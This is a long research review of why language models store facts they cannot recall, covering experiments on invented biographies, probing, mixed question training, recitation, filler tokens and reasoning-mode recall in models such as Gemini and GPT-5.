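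When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy was 99.9 per cent at the earliest position tested. At that position, reordering alone gave 97 per cent accuracy for the employer. Rewording alone gave 5.5 per cent, although it helped with attributes that come earlier in the biography.

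In a position-based probe, a phrase such as "was born on" may itself help the model. The query-based probe avoids this by removing the biography. The model receives only a person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, and the classifier reads the last layer at the end marker. The probe's accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions. When the classifier could not predict an attribute from the name, fine-tuning could not enable the model to answer questions about it either.

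### What the model can use instead of the name

The probes suggest that a model trained on fixed biographies learns something like "the person with this birth date, from this city, who went to this university, works at Meta Platforms". Allen-Zhu and Li call this flawed logic, but it works well for predicting the next token. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so more than 99 per cent of the people have a unique combination. By the third sentence of Anya's biography, a model can therefore identify her without using her name.

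During training, the relevant probability is

P(Meta Platforms | Anya Briar Forger, October 2, 1996, Princeton, MIT, Communications)

and the question asks for

P(Meta Platforms | Anya Briar Forger, employer?)

A model that relies on the birth date and the city to predict a later fact can continue the biography flawlessly, because the preceding text supplies all the earlier facts. A question supplies only the name, and the model has linked only the birth date to the name, so its probability of giving the later fact stays near chance. This also explains why the model answered questions about birth dates best.

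Changing the order of the facts removes this shortcut. If one version of Anya's biography begins with her employer, the model has only her name to predict it from, and a rule based on the name works in every other version too. Rewording prevents the model from relying on particular phrases, but the birth date still comes before the employer every time. That is probably why reordering helped more than rewording. Shuffling the facts once did not help when each person had only one biography, because that person's facts still appeared in only one order.

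Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account by keeping sentences in fixed pairs, so that the university always came before the major and the employer before the work city, while the order of the pairs varied. The second attribute of a pair was much easier to probe once the model had read the first. This is reasonable for the work city, since Menlo Park follows from Meta Platforms. But a model that has linked Menlo Park only to the company has to get from Anya to Meta Platforms before it can answer which city she worked in.

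Allen-Zhu and Li also found the problem in a BERT-style model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The model did well on birth dates and majors but badly on most other attributes. A hidden word in "Bellevue, WA" is easiest to predict from its neighbour, so the model learns to link the city to the state, and training does little to link either to the person.

### Questions during training

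In the experiments so far, the models were trained on the questions only after the biographies. Mixed training combines both in one run. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new models on all the biographies and the questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half, as before. With one biography per person, accuracy rose to 86.6 per cent on bioS and 77.7 per cent on bioR.

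The models learned in an unusual order. They improved first on the training questions, then on the biographies of the same people, then on the biographies of the held-out people, and finally on questions about the held-out people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares from old exam papers and looks up the answers in the textbook. A question gives the model little besides a name, so learning to answer it forces the model to attach the employer to the name. The model can then do the same for people who appear only in biographies.

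About four fifths of the training text in these runs was questions, and smaller shares worked less well. Ordinary training text contains a much smaller share. Allen-Zhu and Li note that 2 per cent of the original Llama's training tokens came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Mixed training has the same advantage in models that already know English. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people. Models trained on the biographies and questions together scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about held-out people than models trained on the questions afterwards. Both groups of models stored the biographies well, so the difference came from recall.

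Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before a fact in the biography with its state after the matching question. When the two were similar enough, the model usually answered correctly. For people's jobs in the Llama model, the states were similar enough in 76 per cent of cases after mixed training and 20 per cent after two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how training updates change the internal state. In mixed training, updates from a biography and from a question about the same fact change it in nearly the same direction. In two-stage training, the model first learns one arrangement of internal states from the biographies, and training on the questions then shifts it towards a different one.

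They also found that their probes did much better with a person's name and a few words about the attribute, such as "was involved in work as", than with the name alone. A question contains both, so this fits the original explanation, but it means that describing a fact as "stored on the name" is a slight simplification.

### Celebrities

Web text contains many descriptions of famous people and few of anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this imbalance by adding another 100,000 invented people, the celebrities, with five reworded and reordered biographies each. The original people, now the minority, kept one biography each in a random order. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only, then tested it only on the minority.

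Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. In bioR, where Llama wrote all the biographies, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. The minority's own biographies had not changed, but the probes could now detect these people's attributes much earlier in the text. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and it did the same for the minority.

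The celebrities and the minority have to appear in similar kinds of text for the minority to benefit. Training on books and Wikipedia articles instead of celebrity biographies did not help the model extract facts about the minority. The gain was also smaller when the celebrities' sentences were in random order and the minority's were in a fixed order. The many biographies of film stars may therefore do less to help a model extract facts about a person the web mentions once, in a list or a court record, than about someone with a short biography.

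Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for the effect in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models on similar biographies and tested them throughout training on unseen sentences about the same people. The models learned in three phases. They first quickly picked up which answers are common overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of a model with no information about any individual. They began to learn who works where only after this plateau.

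The flat period lasted almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, slowly shifted towards the tokens of the person's name. Before this shift, an error about Anya's employer produces adjustments spread over irrelevant words. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the flat period, and the flat period disappeared.

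It also became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The model can learn how to recall facts from a few frequent people and then apply this to the rest. Too much imbalance was harmful, though, because the model began to overfit the frequent people and had too few examples of the rare ones. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards worked better than any fixed mixture tested.

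### How much variety is enough

Variety also has a drawback, which Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured in a much smaller experiment in *Facts in Stats*. They trained tiny models on 100 pairs of tokens, each pair representing a fact, inside sequences of filler from ten patterns. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the patterns, and they tested the models on it in the others.

More variety slowed learning at first, so a moderate amount worked best in short training runs. In longer runs, the most varied data worked best. For some kinds of pattern, models trained on each fact in very few contexts never learned to recall it in a new one, however long the training.

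These models were large enough to do better. Behnia and colleagues show that weights that handle new contexts exist however varied the training text is, but training on uniform data does not find them. When they reused the input and output layers of a model trained on varied data, the remaining layers could learn to recall facts in new contexts even from uniform data. The celebrity effect may work similarly, with varied text about some facts building parts of the network that the model then uses to recall others.

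The kind of variety matters too. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) tested this in real models, using research papers, legal opinions and medical cases that the models had not seen. It reports that, for the same amount of training text, complementary views of the material taught it better than paraphrases did. Five wordings of "she worked at Meta Platforms" may be enough to teach a model who her employer was, but a legal argument has more parts to connect.

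### A fact learned by rote

Allen-Zhu and Li's most pessimistic conclusion is that if a model memorised a fact in one fixed form, fine-tuning may never recover it, however much is done. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where a little fine-tuning recovered a great deal. They made pretrained models memorise invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless symbol and an answer. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", for example, the symbol stands for "mother". The models memorised 100 facts for each of five relations, each in this form only.

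A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly after 20 training passes. One more pass, on half of the facts in a single ordinary wording, raised this to 76 per cent. For facts about book authors, fine-tuning on just one fact brought the model to 76 per cent on wordings it had not trained on. Wu and colleagues tried eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them improved substantially.

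This contradicts the claim that a fact needs varied text, but it fits the explanation based on names. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the symbol come before the answer, so the model cannot rely on a birth date or university instead. Likewise, Anya's birth date, which directly follows her name, was the easiest of her attributes to extract from a fixed biography. When Wu and colleagues left out the symbol and had the models memorise only the pairs of names, fine-tuning no longer worked. The model apparently has to learn the answer from cues that a question will also contain, which either varied text or very short text can ensure.

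However, the two experiments differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues started from pretrained models and taught them a few hundred facts, compared with 600,000 in bioS. Putting a few unrelated facts between "Gene Finley" and the symbol would show how much of the difference in results comes from the surrounding text.

### From invented biographies to real models

In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 124 to 682 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They report similar results in follow-up work with a billion parameters and data on 20 million people. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in larger pretrained models, though only for facts added by fine-tuning.

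Because the attributes are random, a model cannot guess one from another, which makes the test cleaner but also harder. In real life, where people work is related to where and what they studied, so a model can often guess part of an answer. The scoring is also strict, accepting only exact matches. "MIT" would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and Llama's biography of Anya does call it MIT. Strict scoring may have lowered the scores on bioR, but it cannot explain the rise from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent on bioS, where the expected answers and the scoring stayed the same.

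A more important difference is that the web already provides much of the variety. Lincoln's birthplace appears in many wordings and orders, often beside his full name. Allen-Zhu and Li's results therefore imply that real models should fail far less often than models trained on fixed biographies, and they do. GPT-5 missed perhaps one in ten direct questions about Wikipedia facts it had encoded, rather than nine in ten. The explanation also fits the finding that frontier models have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them, since rare facts probably appear in fewer forms. But that finding used page views to measure rarity, and page views track popularity rather than variety of wording. Popular facts are also repeated more often.

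Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied facts that real models had learned from ordinary text. They tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as which continent a place is in. For each relation, they replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, so the answer for every place in Europe became "crab" and the answer for every place in Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and checked whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich.

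Before fine-tuning, they had measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the last token of the name. This predicted success better than whether the model could state the original fact, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across relations within each model. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they accounted for the model's ability to state the fact, the size of the relation and how often the names appear in training text. How a real model attaches a fact to a name therefore seems to affect what further training can do with it. The experiment did not test whether varied text caused the attachment, and it measured how well models learn new labels, not how well they answer questions about old facts.

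In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia after marking the person, place or thing that each name, pronoun or description refers to. A model's accuracy on a question correlated more strongly with the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with the popularity of the Wikipedia page.

Among facts with more than ten such passages, those the largest model got right were also somewhat more likely to have appeared with both names written out. The difference was greatest for facts with over a thousand passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, because nearly all their passages named both. This pattern resembles the benefit of writing "Anya Briar Forger" in place of "she", but it is only a correlation, and facts with explicit names may be easier for other reasons. Gottesman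 and colleagues propose replacing the indirect mentions with names and training again, which would test on real text the effect found with bioS's invented people.

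## Letting the model write before it answers

Someone using a finished model can't improve its training text, but they can let the model write before it answers. Each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next one, so the model can add to its own prompt. If it can recall a fact only when prompted with the passage where it learned that fact, it may be able to generate the passage, or something close to it, and take the answer from there.

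### Starting at the beginning

In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) borrowed two terms from computer memory. Sequential access means reading stored content in order from the beginning, and random access means starting at any point. Reciting a poem from the first line onward is sequential access, while starting at the third line is random access.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on short passages, each with a label such as a number or a title. For 400 passages, the training data also contained requests to recite the passage with a given label. For another 40, it contained only the passages and their labels, to test whether the model could recite these too. With numbers as labels, the model recited 95 per cent of the Wikipedia passages exactly, and it did equally well on passages of random characters.

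Zhu and colleagues then numbered the sentences in each passage and asked the model for one of them. It got 34.5 per cent exactly right, and most of those were first sentences. The model could follow the request, since it got 97 per cent right when the passage was in the prompt. When it recited the whole passage from memory before giving the sentence, it got 98.5 per cent right.

Questions about the passages gave a similar result. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which many questions, such as "How did the war start?", make little sense without the passage. The model had memorised the passages, and each question included the label of the passage it was about. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of label.

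| Test condition | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No passages memorised | 9.0% |
| Passages memorised, direct answer | 20.7–26.7% |
| Passages memorised, recitation before the answer | 54.7–59.7% |
| Passage in the prompt | 73.7% |

When the model answered directly, its accuracy was 24.3 per cent with the right number as the label and 23.3 per cent with a wrong one, so it was making little use of the label. When it recited first, a wrong number cut its accuracy from 57.7 to 18.7 per cent.

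Reordering the training text also helped, as it did with the invented biographies. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on several copies of each passage, each starting with a different sentence, it could produce any requested sentence. Identical copies did not help. Reordering helped much less with questions. With eight random orders of each passage and numbers as labels, accuracy rose only from 24.3 to 29.0 per cent, about half of what the model achieved by reciting.

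A real question doesn't come with a label, so the model also has to find the right passage. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a larger GPT-2 model and about 11,000 passages containing answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Accuracy rose from 12.6 to 16.1 per cent when the model recited a passage before answering. The gain was small partly because the recited text often differed from the right passage. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the largest they tried had 7 billion parameters.

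### Facts that have to be on the page

A model may also need to write a fact down before it can use it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in a 2023 companion study, again using the invented people. They chose models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person. These models could already answer single-fact questions almost perfectly, and Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions that required one more step.

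One such question was whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month. She was born in October, so the answer is yes. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model that answered directly was right 75.9 per cent of the time for people left out of fine-tuning, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A model that first wrote the month was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Most of its remaining errors came from writing the wrong month. It wrote the right one 91 per cent of the time, and a model that then guessed in the other cases would score

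0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.955

or 95.5 per cent, slightly more than the actual figure.

The difference was greater with more categories. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 university majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked whether one person's major was luckier than another's. Even after fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model was right only 53.9 per cent of the time when it answered directly, hardly better than guessing. When it wrote down both majors first, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Training it to write the majors first didn't improve its direct answers.

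The likely reason is that the model learns the rule for the word "October" or "Communications", while the question contains only a name. Once the word is in the text, the model can apply the rule to it. Similarly, some models could give Anya's full birth date but not the year alone. American dates put the year last, so these models had learned to produce it after the month and day.

Around the same time, GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real people. It gave the correct birth date for people in the test 99 per cent of the time. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it to compare the birth dates of two people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing the dates, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time.

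Writing before answering did not help the models identify a person from a description, a task Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search. The models almost never named the right person, even when the question gave all six attributes, unless the training text had put some attributes before the name. GPT-4 had a similar problem with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time.

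The Bible was an exception because its verses have numbers. GPT-4 could turn the backward search into a forward one by identifying a verse, writing its number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. *RECALL* (2025) describes a more general workaround, a two-step prompt. The model first writes out everything it can recall around a line, then looks for the preceding line in that text.

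### Recitation as a prompt

In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already proposed recitation as a prompting method. They compare the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π in an exam. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but can recite 3.1415926535 and count.

Sun and colleagues showed the model a few questions, each with a passage that answers it. The model then wrote a passage for a new question and answered the question with that passage in its context. They had the model do this 20 times and took the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

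| Model | Direct answer | Answer after reciting |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 |

Some of this gain may come from the vote among 20 answers rather than from the passages. A test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, gave a fairer comparison because both methods used a vote among 20 answers. PaLM got 26.5 per cent right when it recited passages first and 23.7 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

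Recited passages helped much less than real ones. Given the true passage, Codex answered 49.3 per cent of the Natural Questions correctly, and reciting provided about a quarter of that gain. For UL2, it provided about an eighth. Sun and colleagues also examined UL2's failures on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. For 21 per cent of the questions, none of the 20 passages contained the answer. For another 20 per cent, at least one attempt gave the right answer, but a wrong answer won the vote.

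In about 12 per cent of individual attempts, UL2 answered correctly even though the passage it had written did not contain the answer. It may have been able to answer those questions without the passage, or the passage may have helped in some other way.

### The same model with and without thinking

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, even without a special prompt, because their developers trained them to do so. This has an obvious benefit for mathematics, but a question such as who wrote a certain book has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such questions.

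The experiments used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let a user turn thinking on or off. The weights stay the same either way, so any difference in the answers must come from how the model uses them. The questions came from two closed-book sets of 1,000 each. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions on many topics, and 903 of them need only one step. EntityQuestions covers the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*, such as record labels and spouses.

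For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 5 of its 100 answers right has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@10 of about 42 per cent.

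Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at higher values of k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score. Thinking must therefore have produced correct answers that the model almost never gave without it. If it had only made the model choose more reliably among answers it already gave fairly often, the scores with and without thinking should have converged as the number of attempts grew.

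Gekhman and colleagues summarize each comparison in a single number, Ω (omega), an average of the relative improvements at every k from 1 to N, with N set to 100:

Ω(N) = Σ k × [(pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k

If thinking raised pass@k by half at every k, Ω would be 50 per cent. Ω weights the improvement at each k by k, so about three quarters of the total weight falls on values of k above 50. It therefore mostly measures how much thinking helps when the model gets many attempts, and pass@1 is more relevant to someone who asks only once.

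Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three models. Gekhman and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models have more hidden knowledge that thinking can bring out. But Ω is a relative measure, so a rise from 10 to 15 per cent counts as much as one from 40 to 60. Qwen3-32B's lower starting accuracy could therefore explain part of the difference.

They also found that thinking did not clearly help more with the SimpleQA-Verified questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than with the simple ones. Few questions had those labels and the margins of error were wide, but this is still some evidence that thinking does more than break a question into parts.

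### Meaningless text

One possible explanation is that the extra text helps regardless of its content. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it starts its answer. Every additional token gives it another pass through the layers, and later tokens can draw on the results of earlier ones through attention.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the model's accuracy on a single answer was 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 0.206 without thinking. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 0.457 to 0.554.

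Because the model might simply work better in thinking mode, perhaps because more of its training was in that mode, Gekhman and colleagues ran a control that left thinking on but used "Let me think." only once. This gave consistently worse results than the long filler, so the length of the text matters too. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly answered 2019 without thinking and after one "Let me think.", but correctly answered 2018 after its own reasoning and after the long filler. Its own reasoning had only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out.

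More filler did not always help. On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω rose with some fluctuation as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily through 16,384 tokens, the longest length tested.

With its own reasoning, the model scored about 0.279 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.569 on EntityQuestions, although these figures leave out a few questions. Filler in thinking mode therefore seems to provide most of the improvement when the model answers once. Over many attempts, real reasoning did better than filler of any length.

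The ability to benefit from filler seems to be fairly new. Allen-Zhu and Li put dots before the answers about birth months and saw no noticeable difference. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recounts that early tests on commercial models found no benefit either. Recent models from Google and Anthropic do benefit, it reports, without any training on filler. On questions that require combining three facts, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent. There, too, the benefit levelled off and then declined as the filler became very long.

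### Related facts

The content of the reasoning could also help. Gekhman and colleagues found few chains of logic in what the models wrote about simple questions. Most of the text consisted of possible answers, related facts or descriptions of searches. The researchers suggest that related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one thing can remind a person of another, and call this factual priming.

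They tested the idea on Gemini-2.5-Flash in four steps:

1. Use a language model to extract the factual statements from each piece of reasoning.
2. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that give away the correct answer, or the answer the model went on to give.
4. Turn thinking off and ask the question again, with the remaining facts in the prompt.

For comparison, they replaced the facts with a sentence saying that there was no factual information, repeated to the same length. The real facts gave much better results on both sets of questions and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking. Turning thinking on and putting the list of facts in place of the model's reasoning worked even better. On EntityQuestions, this method did as well as full thinking with far less text.

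In one example, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king. This is similar to the example of π, since the model reaches the tenth item by going through the first nine.

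The third step keeps statements that mention the right person without saying that this person is the answer, so the model might choose a name from the list instead of retrieving one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried removing every statement that contained the answer. The results were worse than with the fuller list but still considerably better than with filler, so choosing from the list cannot fully explain the improvement.

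Variety may explain another part of the advantage, since the lists of facts differ between attempts while the filler differs only in length. Different lists probably lead to different answers, which can raise pass@k at high k even if no list makes the right answer easier to recall. Sampling many answers from the same list would show how much of the gain remains without this variety.

### False facts along the way

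A model that recalls facts itself may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from 100 pieces of reasoning per question. They excluded reasoning that contained no facts or had facts Gemini could not verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

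These differences exaggerate the harm, because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. The checking model was also told to mark a statement as false if it found no evidence for it, so it may have mislabeled some obscure but true statements.

To account for differences in question difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues plotted each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after correct ones and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy. But random error in the accuracy after correct facts also flattens the line, and some of those accuracies came from as few as ten answers. The slope could therefore be a little below 1 even if false facts did no harm.

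A simulation in which the model keeps only certain reasoning provides better evidence, because it compares average accuracy on the same questions.

| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that contains facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Selecting reasoning with only correct facts improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points on both sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, less than half of the gain came from excluding false facts, and the rest came from requiring the reasoning to contain facts at all. On EntityQuestions, the two steps contributed about equally. The selection relied on web search, which could have been used to look up the answer itself, so the method is not yet closed-book. Gekhman and colleagues suggest training models to prefer reasoning with only correct facts.

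### Why longer thinking does not keep helping

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, reached a more negative conclusion about thinking. They varied how much 14 models thought before answering closed-book questions, and for most of them more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as much.

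This does not contradict the results from turning thinking on and off. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare some thinking with more thinking, and they note that some can still be better than none. The gains they did find ended early. On SimpleQA, both Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 6 percentage points as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores at smaller budgets to the reasoning being cut short.

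More thinking also led some models to give more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. About 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions that the model had declined to answer with less thinking. In one case, it first suggested that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year.

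Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit, similar to Aijaz and colleagues' argument that extra computation cannot produce a fact the model never learned. They apply it to facts that cannot be inferred from others, such as a stranger's birthday. This reasoning does not rule out that extra computation could help the model retrieve a fact its weights already hold.

Thinking can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) documents in Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models that reason are also more likely to make something up when there is nothing to recall. A larger thinking budget did not make this worse, and gpt-oss-20b made up less at a medium thinking setting than at a low one.

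The kind of thinking may matter as well as the amount. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) explicitly prompted reasoning models to think step by step. For gpt-oss-20b, this instruction improved recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but did not help with mathematics. The gains are small, but they suggest that these models do not, by default, reason about facts as well as they could.

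### How many lost facts come back

WikiProfile shows how much of the gap closes with thinking. The first two columns of the table are simple calculations from the profile shares that Calderon and colleagues published. The last column gives recall failures, which remain even with thinking.

| Model | Encoded but not directly recalled: share recovered | Not encoded: share known with thinking | Recall failures, as a share of all facts |
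|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58% | 16% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 13% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 7% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27b | 21% | 2% | 31.6% |

The first four models learned to think during training. Calderon and colleagues report that thinking let models of this kind recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but otherwise did not recall. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models did not have this training, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, and these models recovered a smaller share of such facts.

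Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

Even so, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 could not recall 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts with thinking on. The true figures are probably a little higher, because a fact that the model gets right without thinking counts as directly recalled, even if thinking then leads it to a wrong answer.

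### Recall, inference or more attempts

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for these gains. Thinking might help the model retrieve a stored fact, let it work out the answer from other facts, or make its answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right.

Variety is the easiest explanation to test. More varied answers might raise a model's score on a question from zero correct out of eight to two, but would be unlikely to raise it from two to seven. Calderon and colleagues therefore counted the questions each model answered correctly in at least a given share of attempts. In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased this number at both low and high thresholds, so their answers became more reliable. In three of the four Gemma models, by contrast, prompting the model to reason made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct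 answers less likely, as one would expect if it mainly added variety. The models also differ in size and other training, so this does not prove that training to think makes the difference.

Inference is harder to exclude. A model that never stored where Oasis first played might still infer the venue from facts it has stored about Manchester's clubs. Calderon and colleagues argue that inference, unlike recall, should also work for facts the model has not encoded. Thinking recovered far fewer of these facts than of encoded ones, which favours recall as the explanation.

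For the strongest models, this comparison rests on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40, and it answered about six of those correctly with thinking. GPT-5-mini failed to encode more than 350, so its figures of 52 and 19 per cent are better evidence. But a model that has not stored a fact about an obscure band probably lacks related facts about the band, so inference, like recall, would work less often for such facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer recall as the explanation, partly because the questions do not need several steps.

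In the filler experiment, a correct answer could come from recall or from hidden inference. "Let me think." contains nothing to reason from, which seems to favour recall too, but filler also helps models combine three facts without writing any of them down. Recall and inference hardly differ in the case of the Nepalese kings, where the first nine names could prompt the model to recall the tenth or let it work out who came next.

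Recall still better explains most of the gains in WikiProfile. A model might infer the name of a well-known Manchester club, but it is much less likely to infer the name of a little-known bassist, and a fact counts as known only if the model answers all four wordings of the question correctly.

Reverse questions may be different, because a model can propose candidate answers and check them. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to think about what it had learned. It became good at combining facts, for example concluding that dogs are warm-blooded from separate statements that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. On some of these tasks it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt.

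The model did much worse when it could only reach the answer by reversing a fact. Given the description of an invented celebrity, it could sometimes find the name by generating names and checking whether the description fitted each one. Its accuracy was well above chance, but it often made mistakes when checking and did far worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

These results complicate the claim by Calderon and colleagues that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had overcome the curse and found signs that these models stored the two directions of a fact separately. If a model has stored only the forward direction, it cannot recall the reverse one by thinking. To get from the Boardwalk to Oasis, the model would have to list Manchester bands and check each one,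 and it would fail if it left Oasis off the list.

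## Training a model on questions and answers

Thinking doesn't change a model's weights. Developers can instead train the model to answer questions, hoping it will then do better on other questions about documents it has already learned. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented people, this failed when the model first learned one fixed biography of each person and then trained on the questions, but worked when it trained on both together. For models that learn from ordinary text, the results also depend on when training introduces the questions and how it uses them.

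### Memorised passages in BART

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) ran an early test with real text in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, using BART, a model that learns by restoring hidden parts of a passage. They trained BART on passages from SQuAD and tested whether it could reproduce them. They then trained it on questions and answers about most of the passages and tested it on questions about the rest.

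To test recitation, they hid the words that answered the questions and had BART restore them. It restored 87.3 per cent after studying 20 passages, 34.3 per cent after 1,094 and only 3.9 per cent after 6,020. After studying thousands of passages, the model lacked most of the facts, so training on questions could not have helped it recall them. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the exam only to models that had studied small sets. The table gives the results as percentages. Human judges marked the exam answers.

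| | 20 passages | 160 passages | 547 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words restored after study | 87.3 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| Exam questions right, without study | 0.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Exam questions right, after study | 30.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Exam questions right, after study and with the passage recited first | 40.0 | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| Hidden words restored after question training | 2.8 | 10.9 | 2.4 |

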